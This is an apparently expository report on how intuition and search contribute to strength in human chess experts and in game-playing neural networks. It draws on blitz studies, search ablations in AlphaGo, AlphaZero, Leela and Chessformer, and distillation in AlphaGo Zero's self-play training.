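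Vidulich and Tsang used a measure that avoids the last objection. They studied 20 grandmasters who played both a standard and a blitz tournament in Wijk aan Zee, the Netherlands, in 1998 or 1999, and kept 104 pairs of games so that each player faced the same opponents at both speeds. A chess program compared every move after the opening with the best available move. The researchers averaged the differences over the moves, counting even small ones, and called the result the expected blunder per move.

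| | Standard (about 3 minutes per move) | Blitz (about 7.5 seconds per move) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves that were blunders | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of a blunder, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Expected blunder per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Eighteen of the 20 players were less accurate in blitz. The typical grandmaster at blitz speed was about as inaccurate as a grandmaster losing a slow game. In the standard tournament, the losers' average error was 0.39 pawns per move, compared with 0.15 for the winners.

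On the other hand, the players had 1/24 of the time, and their errors did not quite double. Someone who shares Gobet's view can repeat his argument here, but the study still lacks a comparison with weaker players at either speed. It does rule out the idea that time makes little difference to the very best players.

Burns's 81% indicates that much the same people are good at both speeds, which is compatible with the drop in quality that Vidulich and Tsang measured when players have to hurry. Suppose three players lose 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 pawns per move in slow games and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in blitz. Each is twice as inaccurate in blitz, but their order is the same, so the rank correlation is perfect. Tournament scores could not reveal the decline anyway, because each game has one point to share out however badly both sides play.

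Blitz leaves time for calculation, so the 81% doesn't measure recognition alone. Yu-Hsuan Chang and David Lane found that players in five-minute games save time on most moves to spend it on a few. Stronger players did this more, sometimes thinking about a single move for over a minute and a half, nearly a third of their time. They blundered less than weaker players, and the blunders they did make tended to need deeper calculation to avoid. Memorized openings save time, and a player can also think while the opponent's clock is running. So some of the skill that carries over from slow chess to blitz is probably skill at calculating quickly.

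### Knowing when to think

Vidulich and Tsang also examined 11 world championship matches in which seven champions had 150 minutes each for their first 40 moves. They averaged more than six minutes per move between moves 11 and 20, but less than two between moves 36 and 40. Their errors rose steadily as the deadline approached. After move 40 they received more time, slowed down, and made far fewer mistakes. The comparison is useful because it covers the same people playing the same games, only a few moves apart.

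Moves that took less than a minute were usually better than slower ones. The slow moves were worse because they came from harder positions, not because thinking makes moves worse. These players moved quickly when the position allowed it and stopped to think when it was difficult. Just before the deadline, when they had to hurry, errors in fast moves rose sharply and the advantage of fast moves disappeared.

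Ordinary players do something similar. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12 million online games. For each position, it compared the move a chess engine chose after a very shallow search with the one it chose after a search of 15 plies. The difference in quality between the two moves shows how much there is to gain from calculating. Players spent longer on positions where the gain was larger, and the relationship was stronger among better players. Because players have to decide whether to calculate before they do it, that decision must rest at least partly on a quick impression of the position. Experiments with a fixed time limit cannot detect this use of intuition.

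In a laboratory study by Jerad Moxley and colleagues, players had five minutes to find the best move in a tactical position while thinking aloud. The researchers could then compare the first move that each player mentioned with the one they finally chose. The final moves were better, especially in difficult positions, and this was true of both the stronger group (average rating 2194) and the weaker one (1836). Vidulich and Tsang report how often the players stayed with their first idea:

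| | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

The stronger players seem to have known when their first idea was good enough. In difficult positions they abandoned it nearly four times out of five. Chassy and colleagues object that the first move mentioned is a poor measure of intuition, because players in such studies typically spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they propose a move. The objection is fair, but it also suggests that the study understates what thinking adds, since players had already done some thinking before they named a move. First ideas may also be less useful to players below the elite. When Raab and colleagues repeated an earlier study of first-generated moves with somewhat weaker but still expert players, the first option was no longer clearly better than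 the later ones.

The difficulty of the positions may also explain why de Groot found so little difference in search. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, gave players very complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper, searched faster and considered more positions. The strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times those in earlier research. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that earlier studies had vastly underestimated how much experts can search, and that players switch between search and recognition as the task demands.

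### Does practice deepen search?

Chess is too complicated for researchers to work out exactly how far ahead a player looked before a particular move. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game still has about 10^16 possible positions, too many to memorize.

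The researchers inferred how deeply each player searched by fitting a model to that player's moves. The model scores a position by counting features such as unfinished rows and giving each a weight. It then extends the most promising line of play, drops low-scoring ones, and repeats. To make humanlike mistakes, it adds random noise to its scores and sometimes leaves out a feature. Planning depth is the length of the best line it has found when it stops. The model predicted about 41% of people's moves exactly. It also partly predicted how long they thought and where on the board they looked, which is some evidence that people search in a similar way.

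Thirty people played the game over five sessions and improved by about 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed about 36 points to deeper planning and about 46 to overlooking fewer features, while the quality of the feature weights got slightly worse. These estimates are noisy and do not add up exactly. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, who started with poorer weights, all three components improved.

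This supports the view that practice makes people search deeper, but they may search deeper because they have become better at recognizing features. In a memory test, better players were especially good at reconstructing the features that the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who see these features more clearly can evaluate more positions per second and so look further ahead. They also expect experts in chess or Go to depend more on learned features than players of this game do, because the important features in those games are much less obvious. Their "experts" had played only about 100 games, far less practice than the 10,000 hours that Chase and Simon thought a chess master needs.

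In a time-pressure experiment with the same game, players did not play better when they had 20 seconds per move instead of five. By the model's estimates, they planned further ahead with the extra time but also overlooked more features on the board, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper search.

### Judging a game for the first time

Chunks and templates take years to acquire, so they cannot explain how people judge a game they have never played. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied this with 121 two-player variations on tic-tac-toe, most of them new to the participants. The games differed in board size and rules. For example, the second player might get two pieces on the first turn, or a player who completed a row might lose.

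The researchers explain people's judgments with a model they call the Intuitive Gamer. To choose a move, the model looks one step ahead and scores each legal move by how much it advances the player's own rows and blocks the opponent's. It then picks a move at random, favoring those with higher scores. To judge whether a game is fair, it simulates about six games against itself in this way and checks who wins.

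In the first experiment, 238 people read the rules and estimated how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. The model explained 81% of the variance in their average estimates, which is about as much as any model could, since one half of the participants predicted the other half only about that well. A version that searched about five steps ahead explained 65%, and one that moved entirely at random explained 47%. People's estimates were fairly accurate. In the 78 games for which the researchers could work out the result of perfect play, that result explained 62% of the variance in the estimates.

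Another 302 people played some of the games against each other, once each. The Intuitive Gamer fit their moves better than either the deeper model or the random model in 37 of 41 games. It did less well on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on some of the games where completing a row loses. Towards the end of a game, models that searched deeper did about as well, perhaps because there were fewer moves left to consider.

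On this account, a first impression of a new game comes from a few simple simulations, without any stored patterns from that game. Whether that counts as intuition depends on how one defines the word, because the model scores the legal moves one by one and plays imaginary games through to the end, but never compares long lines of play. Collins and colleagues inferred that people imagine about six games from how much their answers varied, not from direct observation, and a version of the model in which the imaginary games could stop early fitted about as well.

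These players judged many of the games sensibly without ever having searched them, which bears on whether good judgment must come from earlier search. But the games were not completely unfamiliar, since most people know that three in a row is a threat. Collins and colleagues leave open whether such simple rules of thumb would help someone seeing chess or Go for the first time.

### When is a quick judgment trustworthy?

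Outside games, there is often no rating or computer analysis to show whether an expert's judgment is sound. Kahneman and Klein started from opposite views of expert intuition. Klein admired the intuition of firefighters, while Kahneman was struck by the errors of clinicians and statisticians. They still agreed on the two conditions described earlier, a predictable environment, meaning one that gives reliable signs of what will happen next, and a chance to learn its patterns.

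An experienced fire commander can learn to sense that a building is about to collapse, because the building probably gives some warning first. A trader has little to learn from, since a share price already reflects whatever public information would predict it. Intuition can still develop where outcomes are uncertain, as when poker players learn to recognize a good bet despite the luck involved. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, that the environment offer reliable cues. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, highly educated specialists made long-term political forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

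Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them and making his own predictions come true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that teach such false lessons "wicked".

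Kahneman's misplaced confidence in his officer assessments was not unusual, because skilled and unskilled intuitions feel much the same to the person who has them. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at some top American universities got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones, although checking the answer takes only a moment.

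The conditions apply to tasks more than to people. Auditors can be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. They treat chess as one of the few exceptions, where a master never meets a genuinely new challenge.

Chess masters' skill seems to depend partly on how well they know the opening. Merim Bilalić and colleagues tested players on positions from openings they specialized in and from openings they did not play. Chassy and Gobet report that players did worse in the unfamiliar openings, both in remembering positions and in solving problems, by about one standard deviation of skill, or 200 Elo points. A grandmaster in an unfamiliar opening would therefore perform like an ordinary master. This drop is roughly twice the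 one Kasparov showed when he played half a dozen opponents at once, even though Bilalić's players had the same time to think in both kinds of position.

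## How well do game-playing networks do with search switched off?

A grandmaster with seven seconds for a move can still calculate a little, so experiments on people never remove search completely. A programmer can easily remove it from a game-playing program, because the search is a separate piece of software wrapped around the network. The program then plays whichever move the network rates highest. Researchers call this a search ablation.

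### AlphaGo, one component at a time

The original AlphaGo used a policy network, a value network and quick playouts to the end of the game. Silver and colleagues built versions without one or more of these and ran a tournament between them, giving each version five seconds per move on the same kind of machine.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Tree search | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
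| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | Yes | 1,655 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | 1,457 |

Only the version rated 1,517 plays without search. The version with just a value network still builds a search tree, using a simpler policy based on small board patterns in place of the missing policy network, so it isn't another case of pure judgment.

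With a rating of 1,517, the policy network alone played at the level of a good amateur. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with roughly one amateur rank, or dan. Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, ranked 2 dan on a Go server and was rated 1,298 in the tournament. Crazy Stone, a leading commercial program, ranked 6 dan and was rated 1,929. These comparisons put the network at about 3 or 4 dan. The professional Fan Hui was rated much higher, at 2,908.

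Without search, the policy network chose each move in a few milliseconds and won 78% of its games against a version that searched using playouts alone, with 48 processors and five seconds per move.

This policy network had learned only to imitate human moves. Silver and colleagues trained a second one further by playing it against earlier versions of itself. It beat the first in more than 80% of their games and won 85% of its games against Pachi, which was running 100,000 simulations per move. The best previous network of this kind had won 11% against Pachi. Silver and colleagues concluded that their networks matched state-of-the-art search programs without any look-ahead. That conclusion is fair for Pachi but too generous for stronger programs. An 80% score corresponds to a lead of about 240 rating points, which would put the second network at around 1,760, still well below Crazy Stone.

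The table also shows roughly which component mattered most. Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating by 813 points, removing the playouts by 713, and removing the value network by 474. But these figures depend on what else is in the program. The policy network added 959 points to a search that had only playouts, and 522 to one that had only the value network. The components partly do the same job, so none of them accounts for a fixed share of AlphaGo's strength.

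Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo with reduced search. At two seconds per move, it had a rating of 2,203 with a single search thread, and each doubling up to 32 threads added between 89 and 190 points, with larger gains from the earlier doublings. The single-threaded version was rated almost 700 points above the policy network alone, which closed about half of the 1,373-point gap between the policy network and the full program.

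### AlphaGo Zero's raw network

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that outputs both move probabilities and a value. The network learned partly by predicting the moves its own search had chosen. The researchers tested it with and without search after it had trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself.

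| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The raw network was rated 89 points below the program that had beaten Fan Hui, a European champion, 5–0. That gap corresponds to an expected score of 0.37 per game. The older program ran on 176 graphics processors and searched for five seconds per move, so a single forward pass of the new network could replace nearly all of that computation. The two AlphaGo papers give almost identical ratings for the older program, which suggests that they use the same scale. If so, the raw network was also about 150 points stronger than Fan Hui.

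Compared with its own searching version, the same network looks hopeless. The gap of 2,130 points gives

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)) ≈ 0.000005,

or about one point in 211,000 games. Nobody played anything like that many games, so the figure is an extrapolation through opponents of intermediate strength. Elo ratings also tend to exaggerate differences among closely related programs, because a slightly better version of the same player can beat its predecessor very consistently. Even so, the difference is enormous.

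The two comparisons give mixed support to the idea that judgment and search are interchangeable. A better network made up for the loss of an older program's search, but better judgment did not make search less useful. In the original AlphaGo, search and the components that came with it added 1,373 Elo points to the policy network. In AlphaGo Zero, search added 2,130 to a much stronger network.

### Chess with and without search

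Chess should be harder for a network without search, because a single overlooked capture can decide the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared several chess networks in one tournament, including those from AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same design. They also trained their own 270-million-parameter transformer (the kind of network behind language models) to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would rate each move. The test included 10,000 puzzles, each counted as solved only if the player found every move of the solution.

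| Player | How it chooses a move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| 270M transformer | Scores each legal move | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | Searches 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

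Without search, Leela's policy network had an expected score of about 0.04 points per game against Leela with 400 simulations, and its value network about 0.07. The corresponding figures for AlphaZero are 0.02 and 0.06. Yet Leela's value network alone came within 52 rating points of AlphaZero with search, which is close to an even match. As in Go, a better network could make up for its lack of search against a weaker program, but not against the same network with search.

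There is some doubt about which Leela network this was. Ruoss and colleagues describe the network, T82, as convolutional, an older design that combines information from small groups of neighbouring squares. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) lists a T82 of similar dimensions as a transformer. The high ratings suggest that it was a transformer, since a large convolutional Leela network did much worse without search in a later tournament.

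Puzzle scores understate the gap between the networks and the programs that search. The 270M transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but was 171 points weaker in games. A puzzle starts from a position known to have a winning move. Most positions in a game have no such move, and a player must get through dozens of them without a serious mistake.

### How searchless is searchless?

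The value versions in this tournament still looked one ply ahead, because they scored the position after each legal move. Monroe and Chalmers say in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) that this emulates a depth-one search, which seems right.

The 270M transformer is somewhere between these and the policy versions. It takes the current position and a proposed move and estimates the chance of winning after that move, so it never has to set up the new position. But it still has to evaluate each legal move in a separate pass and compare the results. Only the policy versions fully meet this report's definition of intuition.

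In the tournament, AlphaZero gained 215 points and Leela gained 126 by switching from policy to value. Some of that gain may not come from looking ahead, because a network can be better at judging positions than at ranking moves. Ruoss and colleagues tried to separate such effects with a smaller transformer. A version that scored each move solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, compared with 65.7% for a version that named the best move in one pass. However, the first version had learned from about 15 billion scored moves, and the second from about 530 million positions with one best move each. Most of the difference disappeared when all the versions learned from the same amount of data.

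The transformer also had some outside help. A network that receives only the current position can't keep track of a plan from one move to the next. If it has one mate in three moves and another in five, it may rate both as certain wins and switch between them until it makes a mistake. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish check the network's five best moves and choose among them whenever all five had a predicted winning chance above 99%. They also added a rule that treated a threefold repetition as a draw. Both corrections are small, but the first means that a search engine sometimes chose the closing moves in games the network had effectively won.

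### Why one network has ratings of 2,895 and 2,299

The 270M transformer became known for its rating of 2,895 in blitz games against people on the website Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues called this grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, its rating was 2,299. The tournament rating does not independently confirm this lower figure, because Ruoss and colleagues used the lower figure to set the tournament scale.

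The network is rated 2,895 against people and 2,299 against programs. On a single scale, a player with the first rating would score 0.97 points per game against a player with the second, so these two ratings of the same network must be on different scales. People on Lichess seldom play programs, so few games connect the two groups and their ratings can drift apart. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that people tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. They add that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably.

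Comparing ratings across the two groups can be misleading. When the network played in the same tournament as the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data, it was 412 points weaker. Comparing Stockfish's rating of 2,713 against programs with the network's 2,895 from the other group would wrongly suggest that the network was stronger.

Miłosz and colleagues (August 2026) use the word "master" rather than "grandmaster", which they think goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings run well above over-the-board tournament ratings for players of equal strength. The only evidence from games against people comes from online blitz and a five-game exhibition against an opponent rated 2,100. Miłosz and colleagues think the question would have to be settled at classical time controls, which none of these networks has played. Ruoss and colleagues had conceded part of this, saying their claim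 held only against human opponents.

The caution about blitz is especially important because a slower game would help only the human player. In the study by Vidulich and Tsang, grandmasters lost nearly twice as much per move in blitz as in slow games, while a network that runs a fixed number of passes plays no better with more time. The blitz rating of 2,895 is good evidence that the network can beat strong players in fast games. "Master" is a reasonable description until someone tests the network against people in slower games.

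### The strongest searchless chess player so far

Leela's developers have since moved to a transformer design called Chessformer, which treats each of the 64 squares as a unit and adapts to the ways pieces move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) rates a 191-million-parameter version on a scale where the 270M transformer again has 2,299.

| Network | Policy only | Value of each legal move |
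|---|---|---|
| Leela's older convolutional network | 2,096 | 2,168 |
| 270M transformer | – | 2,299 |
| Chessformer, 2024 version | 2,347 | 2,385 |
| Chessformer, 2026 version | 2,374 | 2,466 |

The 2024 figures come from separate matches that Monroe and Chalmers ran against the 270M transformer, and the 2026 ratings have a margin of about 37 points either way, so it is uncertain how much the policy improved between the two versions. Chessformer's lead over the 270M transformer is clearer, as its policy was 75 points stronger with one forward pass and less than a fiftieth of the computation. With one pass per legal move, Chessformer reached 2,466, about the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations in the earlier tournament, though small differences between separate tournaments mean little. Monroe and Chalmers list AlphaZero's policy at 1,620 and its value network at 1,853, about 150 points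 below the ratings in the table above. They took their AlphaZero ratings from Ruoss and colleagues.

Monroe and colleagues also tested Chessformer and the convolutional network in the full Leela program. Without search, Chessformer led by 278 points using its policy and 298 using its value estimates. With search, it led by a little over 100. The two tests used different opponents and conditions, and gaps tend to shrink among very strong chess programs because they draw so often. Still, a smaller lead is what we would expect if search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes.

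A single pass does worst when the solution is long. Miłosz and colleagues tested Chessformer's policy on positions with a forced mate and counted a position as solved only if every move preserved the mate. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates give more chances to go wrong, but their first moves also seem harder to find. If the position after the first correct move of a mate in five is as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds that first move about 75% of the time (0.580/0.772), compared with 99% for the first move of a mate in two.

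The network also evaluates some positions better than a deep search does. Monroe and Chalmers describe an endgame from a match between Leela and Stockfish in which Leela was losing but could set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break through. Their 2024 network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish had examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as easily winning. Its evaluation stayed high for more than 100 moves, and the game was a draw. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to illustrate their network's strengths, so it isn't evidence of how common such positions are. But it shows that a network with a much lower overall rating can still evaluate particular kinds of position better.

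### Does a network built for search play its best without it?

A search ablation measures how much weaker a particular program plays without its search, not how well a network could play if it had been designed to play alone. A policy network playing alone has to rank the best move first, but one that guides a search only has to put that move on a short list, which the search then ranks.

AlphaGo's developers trained one policy network to imitate human moves and a second to win games. The second played much better without search, but the full program was stronger with the first, so they used the first to guide the search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose among a varied group of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on a single best move.

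In another experiment, Silver and colleagues used a larger policy network and averaged its output over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it won 69% of games against AlphaGo's standard policy network. Inside the full program, it won only 5%, because each evaluation took more than ten times as long and the program searched far fewer positions.

Removing a search of 400 simulations also removes nearly all of the program's computation, so some of the lost strength might come from having less computation of any kind. In the same experiment, the larger network won 67% of its games without averaging, and running it eight times per move raised its score by only two percentage points, about 16 Elo. This is some evidence that looking ahead helps for a reason other than the extra computation. However, averaging over reflections is a crude way to use computation, and using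 it for a bigger network would probably help more.

Chessformer's mistakes fit the idea that its policy produces a short list of candidate moves. On a set of 100,000 puzzles, Miłosz and colleagues found 6,840 positions where the policy chose the wrong move, and in 71% of them the right move was its second choice. In one fairly easy puzzle, the policy ranked the winning queen sacrifice third. The network's value estimate after the sacrifice was 100%, so it would have found the move by looking one ply ahead.

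Miłosz and colleagues argue that learning to imitate a search is poor preparation for playing without one. The network learns how much a search examined each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move when playing without search. It also learns from games in which both sides search, and its own weaker play leads to different positions. To correct this, they trained Chessformer further by having it play against itself without search, while discouraging it from dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising.

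The best of the eight versions gained about 17 Elo points. That figure is probably slightly too high, since it is the largest of several similar results and each version had only one training run. A control version trained only on puzzle solutions improved from 93.9% to 96.8% on the puzzles but lost 258 Elo points in playing strength. Training for searchless play can evidently weaken a network's play if it covers the wrong positions. The additional training lasted only 2,000 steps, so the results don't establish how much a network could gain if it learned to play without search from the start.

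*Mastering Chinese Chess AI(Xiangqi) Without Search* (2024) applies that broader approach to xiangqi. Its network first imitated human play, then improved through reinforcement learning, using the results of its own moves. It reached the level of the top 0.1% of human players and handled over a thousand times as many positions per second as programs using MCTS. This confirms that searchless training can produce a strong player, although a human percentile is hard to compare with the chess ratings.

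A network's strength without search is a minimum estimate of how good its judgment could be, but there is only weak evidence that the estimate is much too low. Ruoss and colleagues designed their transformer to play without search and trained it on 15 billion move ratings. Leela's networks are designed to guide a search, yet they play better than the transformer even without one. Ruoss and colleagues attribute much of Leela's success to adaptations for chess. They also found that making their own network deeper while keeping its total size fixed stopped helping at around 16 layers. They could not say whether closing the remaining gap to Stockfish would take a larger network or a different design.

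## Is a network's judgment just search done in advance?

Nearly all the strong chess networks that play without search learned from a program that searches. The 270M transformer learned to predict Stockfish's ratings of moves, and Leela's networks learned to predict which moves a tree search would examine most. Researchers call this distillation, or training a network to reproduce the results of a slower process. A critic can therefore accept that these networks judge positions well without searching, but argue that they have no judgment of their own, only the results of earlier searches.

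AlphaGo Zero is a good test of whether a network's judgment is just search done in advance. It learned without human games, using only the rules, its own searches and the results of its own games.

### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

The network starts with random weights, so its first move probabilities and evaluations are meaningless. Training then repeats four steps.

1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move, it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the best network so far. This takes about 0.4 seconds.
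2. For each position, it records the share of visits that the search gave to each move. When the game ends, it also records who won.
3. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the visit shares and its value estimate comes closer to the result.
4. The adjusted network plays 400 games against the best network so far, with both using search. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over as the guide for the next games.

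The loop works because the search usually chooses much better moves than the network alone. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because it takes one policy and returns a stronger one. The network learns to approximate the stronger policy in a single forward pass, and the next search starts from that approximation.

Step 3 reduces a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

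Here z is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the result the network predicted. The visit shares are π and the network's move probabilities are p. The product π·log p is the sum, over all moves, of each move's visit share times the logarithm of its probability. The network's weights are θ, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The constant c is 0.0001, so the last term is a mild penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

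Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the search visits them 400, 1,000 and 200 times. The visit shares are 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125, and the middle term of the loss is 1.17. If the network's probabilities matched the shares, the term would fall to 0.90. It can't reach zero, because the search divided its visits among several moves. Suppose also that the network predicted +0.2 and the player lost. The first term is then (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the estimate for positions like this one. Over many games, the average result is the estimate with the smallest squared error. If players win 70% of the games from similar positions and lose the rest, the best estimate is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4.

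The two outputs therefore have different training targets. The move probabilities are trained to match the results of a search, while the value estimate is trained on how games turned out rather than on a search's evaluation of the position. A search did, however, choose the moves in those games.

### How much search does training replace?

If training is search done in advance, more training should make up for less search during play, at a rate that can be measured. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured that rate for Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions from various stages of training. During training, the networks searched 64 positions (nodes) per move. Jones then had some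 of the 9×9 networks play while searching between 1 and 512 nodes per move.

For a given playing strength, ten times as much computation in training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. Suppose a network needs a 225-node search to reach some level, and its size stays fixed, so that the computation per move depends only on the number of nodes. With ten times the training, it would need 15 nodes, and with a hundred times, it would need one. A single-node search evaluates only the current position, so any further training could make the player stronger but could not reduce the search.

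Training a network more so that it can search less saves compute overall only after many moves, because training takes far more compute than a single move. A small network that can play perfectly on the 9×9 board uses about 500,000 arithmetic operations per forward pass, so cutting its search from 225 nodes to 15 saves about 105 million operations per move. If the original training took 10^15 operations, ten times as much training adds 9 × 10^15, and the network has to play about 86 million moves before the savings make up for it.

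The result surprised Jones, who had expected a given improvement to take much less computation during play than during training. Jones reasoned that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

In Hex, then, judgment and search are interchangeable over a wide range. This may be less true of other games. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network was still more than 2,000 Elo points weaker without search than with it, so in Go training was far from replacing search. All of Jones's networks also learned from searches, so we can't tell from the exchange rate whether a network could learn good judgment without them.

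### What does the network store?

The chess transformer can judge positions that no search in its training started from. This rules out the crudest version of the claim, that the network is like Shannon's dictionary of chess positions with the answers filled in by a search. Ruoss and colleagues found that only 14.7% of the positions in their test games had appeared in the training data, and most of those were from the opening. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared there, yet the transformer solved 95.4% of the puzzles.

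A more careful version of the claim is that the network has learned patterns from a very large number of search results. That is surely part of the explanation. But if the search were the main source of the network's quality, a better search should produce a better network. Ruoss and colleagues tested this prediction with a small network by giving Stockfish more time to rate each move in the training data.

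| Stockfish's time per move | Puzzles the network solved |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 84.0% |
| 0.1 seconds | 85.4% |
| 0.2 seconds | 84.3% |
| 0.5 seconds | 83.3% |

The test used 1,000 puzzles, so differences of a point or so are mostly noise. Ten times as much search made no visible difference to this network, but larger networks played better. With the full training data, networks of 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters had tournament ratings of 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299.

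Silver and colleagues found something similar in Go when they trained four networks on one fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games. A newer type of layer raised the program's rating in play with search by over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. All four networks were trained on the results of the same searches, so the whole difference came from how they learned from them.

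Even the 270M-parameter transformer stayed 412 Elo points below the Stockfish configuration it was trained on, as the stored-search hypothesis predicts. The gap also shows how much of Stockfish's playing strength the network didn't learn.

What a network learns about a position depends on how often that position comes up. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks with AlphaZero's method on Connect Four and three other games. In Connect Four, they compared the networks' value estimates with exact results from a program that solves positions by search. The estimates were best for the most common positions and tended to get worse for rarer ones. The solver, by contrast, needed exponentially more time for common positions than for the rare late ones, because common positions come early in the game, with most of the tree still ahead. If the networks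 had evaluated positions by looking ahead to the end of the game, they should have done better on the late ones. Instead, they did better on the positions they had more experience with, as one would expect if they were averaging past results.

The chess transformer results are slight evidence of the same thing. Ruoss and colleagues normally removed duplicate positions from the training data. When they instead let common positions appear as often as in real games, a small network solved 49.9% of the puzzles instead of 83.3%, so training on common positions evidently helped little with unusual ones.

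The phrase "stored search" also leaves out how much judgment a search contains, and it is just as accurate to say that the search is made of stored judgment. AlphaGo Zero's search evaluates each new position with the network's own value estimate. The search combines these estimates so that they correct one another, and the network learns from the result. The only outside information is the rules, including the score of a finished game. Stockfish's search also relies on an evaluation network, which learned from an earlier version of Stockfish with human rules of thumb built in.

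For the same reason, the loop sets no fixed limit on the network's strength. In each round, the network is weaker than the search it copies. But after 40 days, the network without search was far stronger than the searches in the first rounds, which used a random network and produced random-looking moves.

### Can judgment improve without a search to copy?

Networks that learn from human games are the obvious place to look for a counterexample to the claim that strong judgment always depends on an earlier search. AlphaGo's first policy network, which only imitated people, reached a good amateur level. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from text, presumably including many recorded games. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, it solved 66.5% of the chess puzzles and was rated 1,755 against other programs on Lichess. AlphaZero's policy network, which learned from tree search,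 solved 56.1% of the puzzles.

Networks trained on human games show only that a network's judgment need not be learned from a machine's search, since the people in those games were calculating. Human games may also be worse training data than machine search. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's design on games by strong amateurs and professionals. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train from scratch. Both played with search, so their games compare what each network contributes to a search.

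Better evidence comes from networks that improved using only game results. AlphaGo's second policy network became stronger than the first without copying a tree search. Training made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable, though the network still started from human play.

The searchless self-play that Miłosz and colleagues used on Chessformer works in a similar way. Their method compares the network's estimate of its chances before and after each move. If the estimated score rises from 55% to 65%, the move did better than expected, so training makes it more probable. This training made the network slightly stronger.

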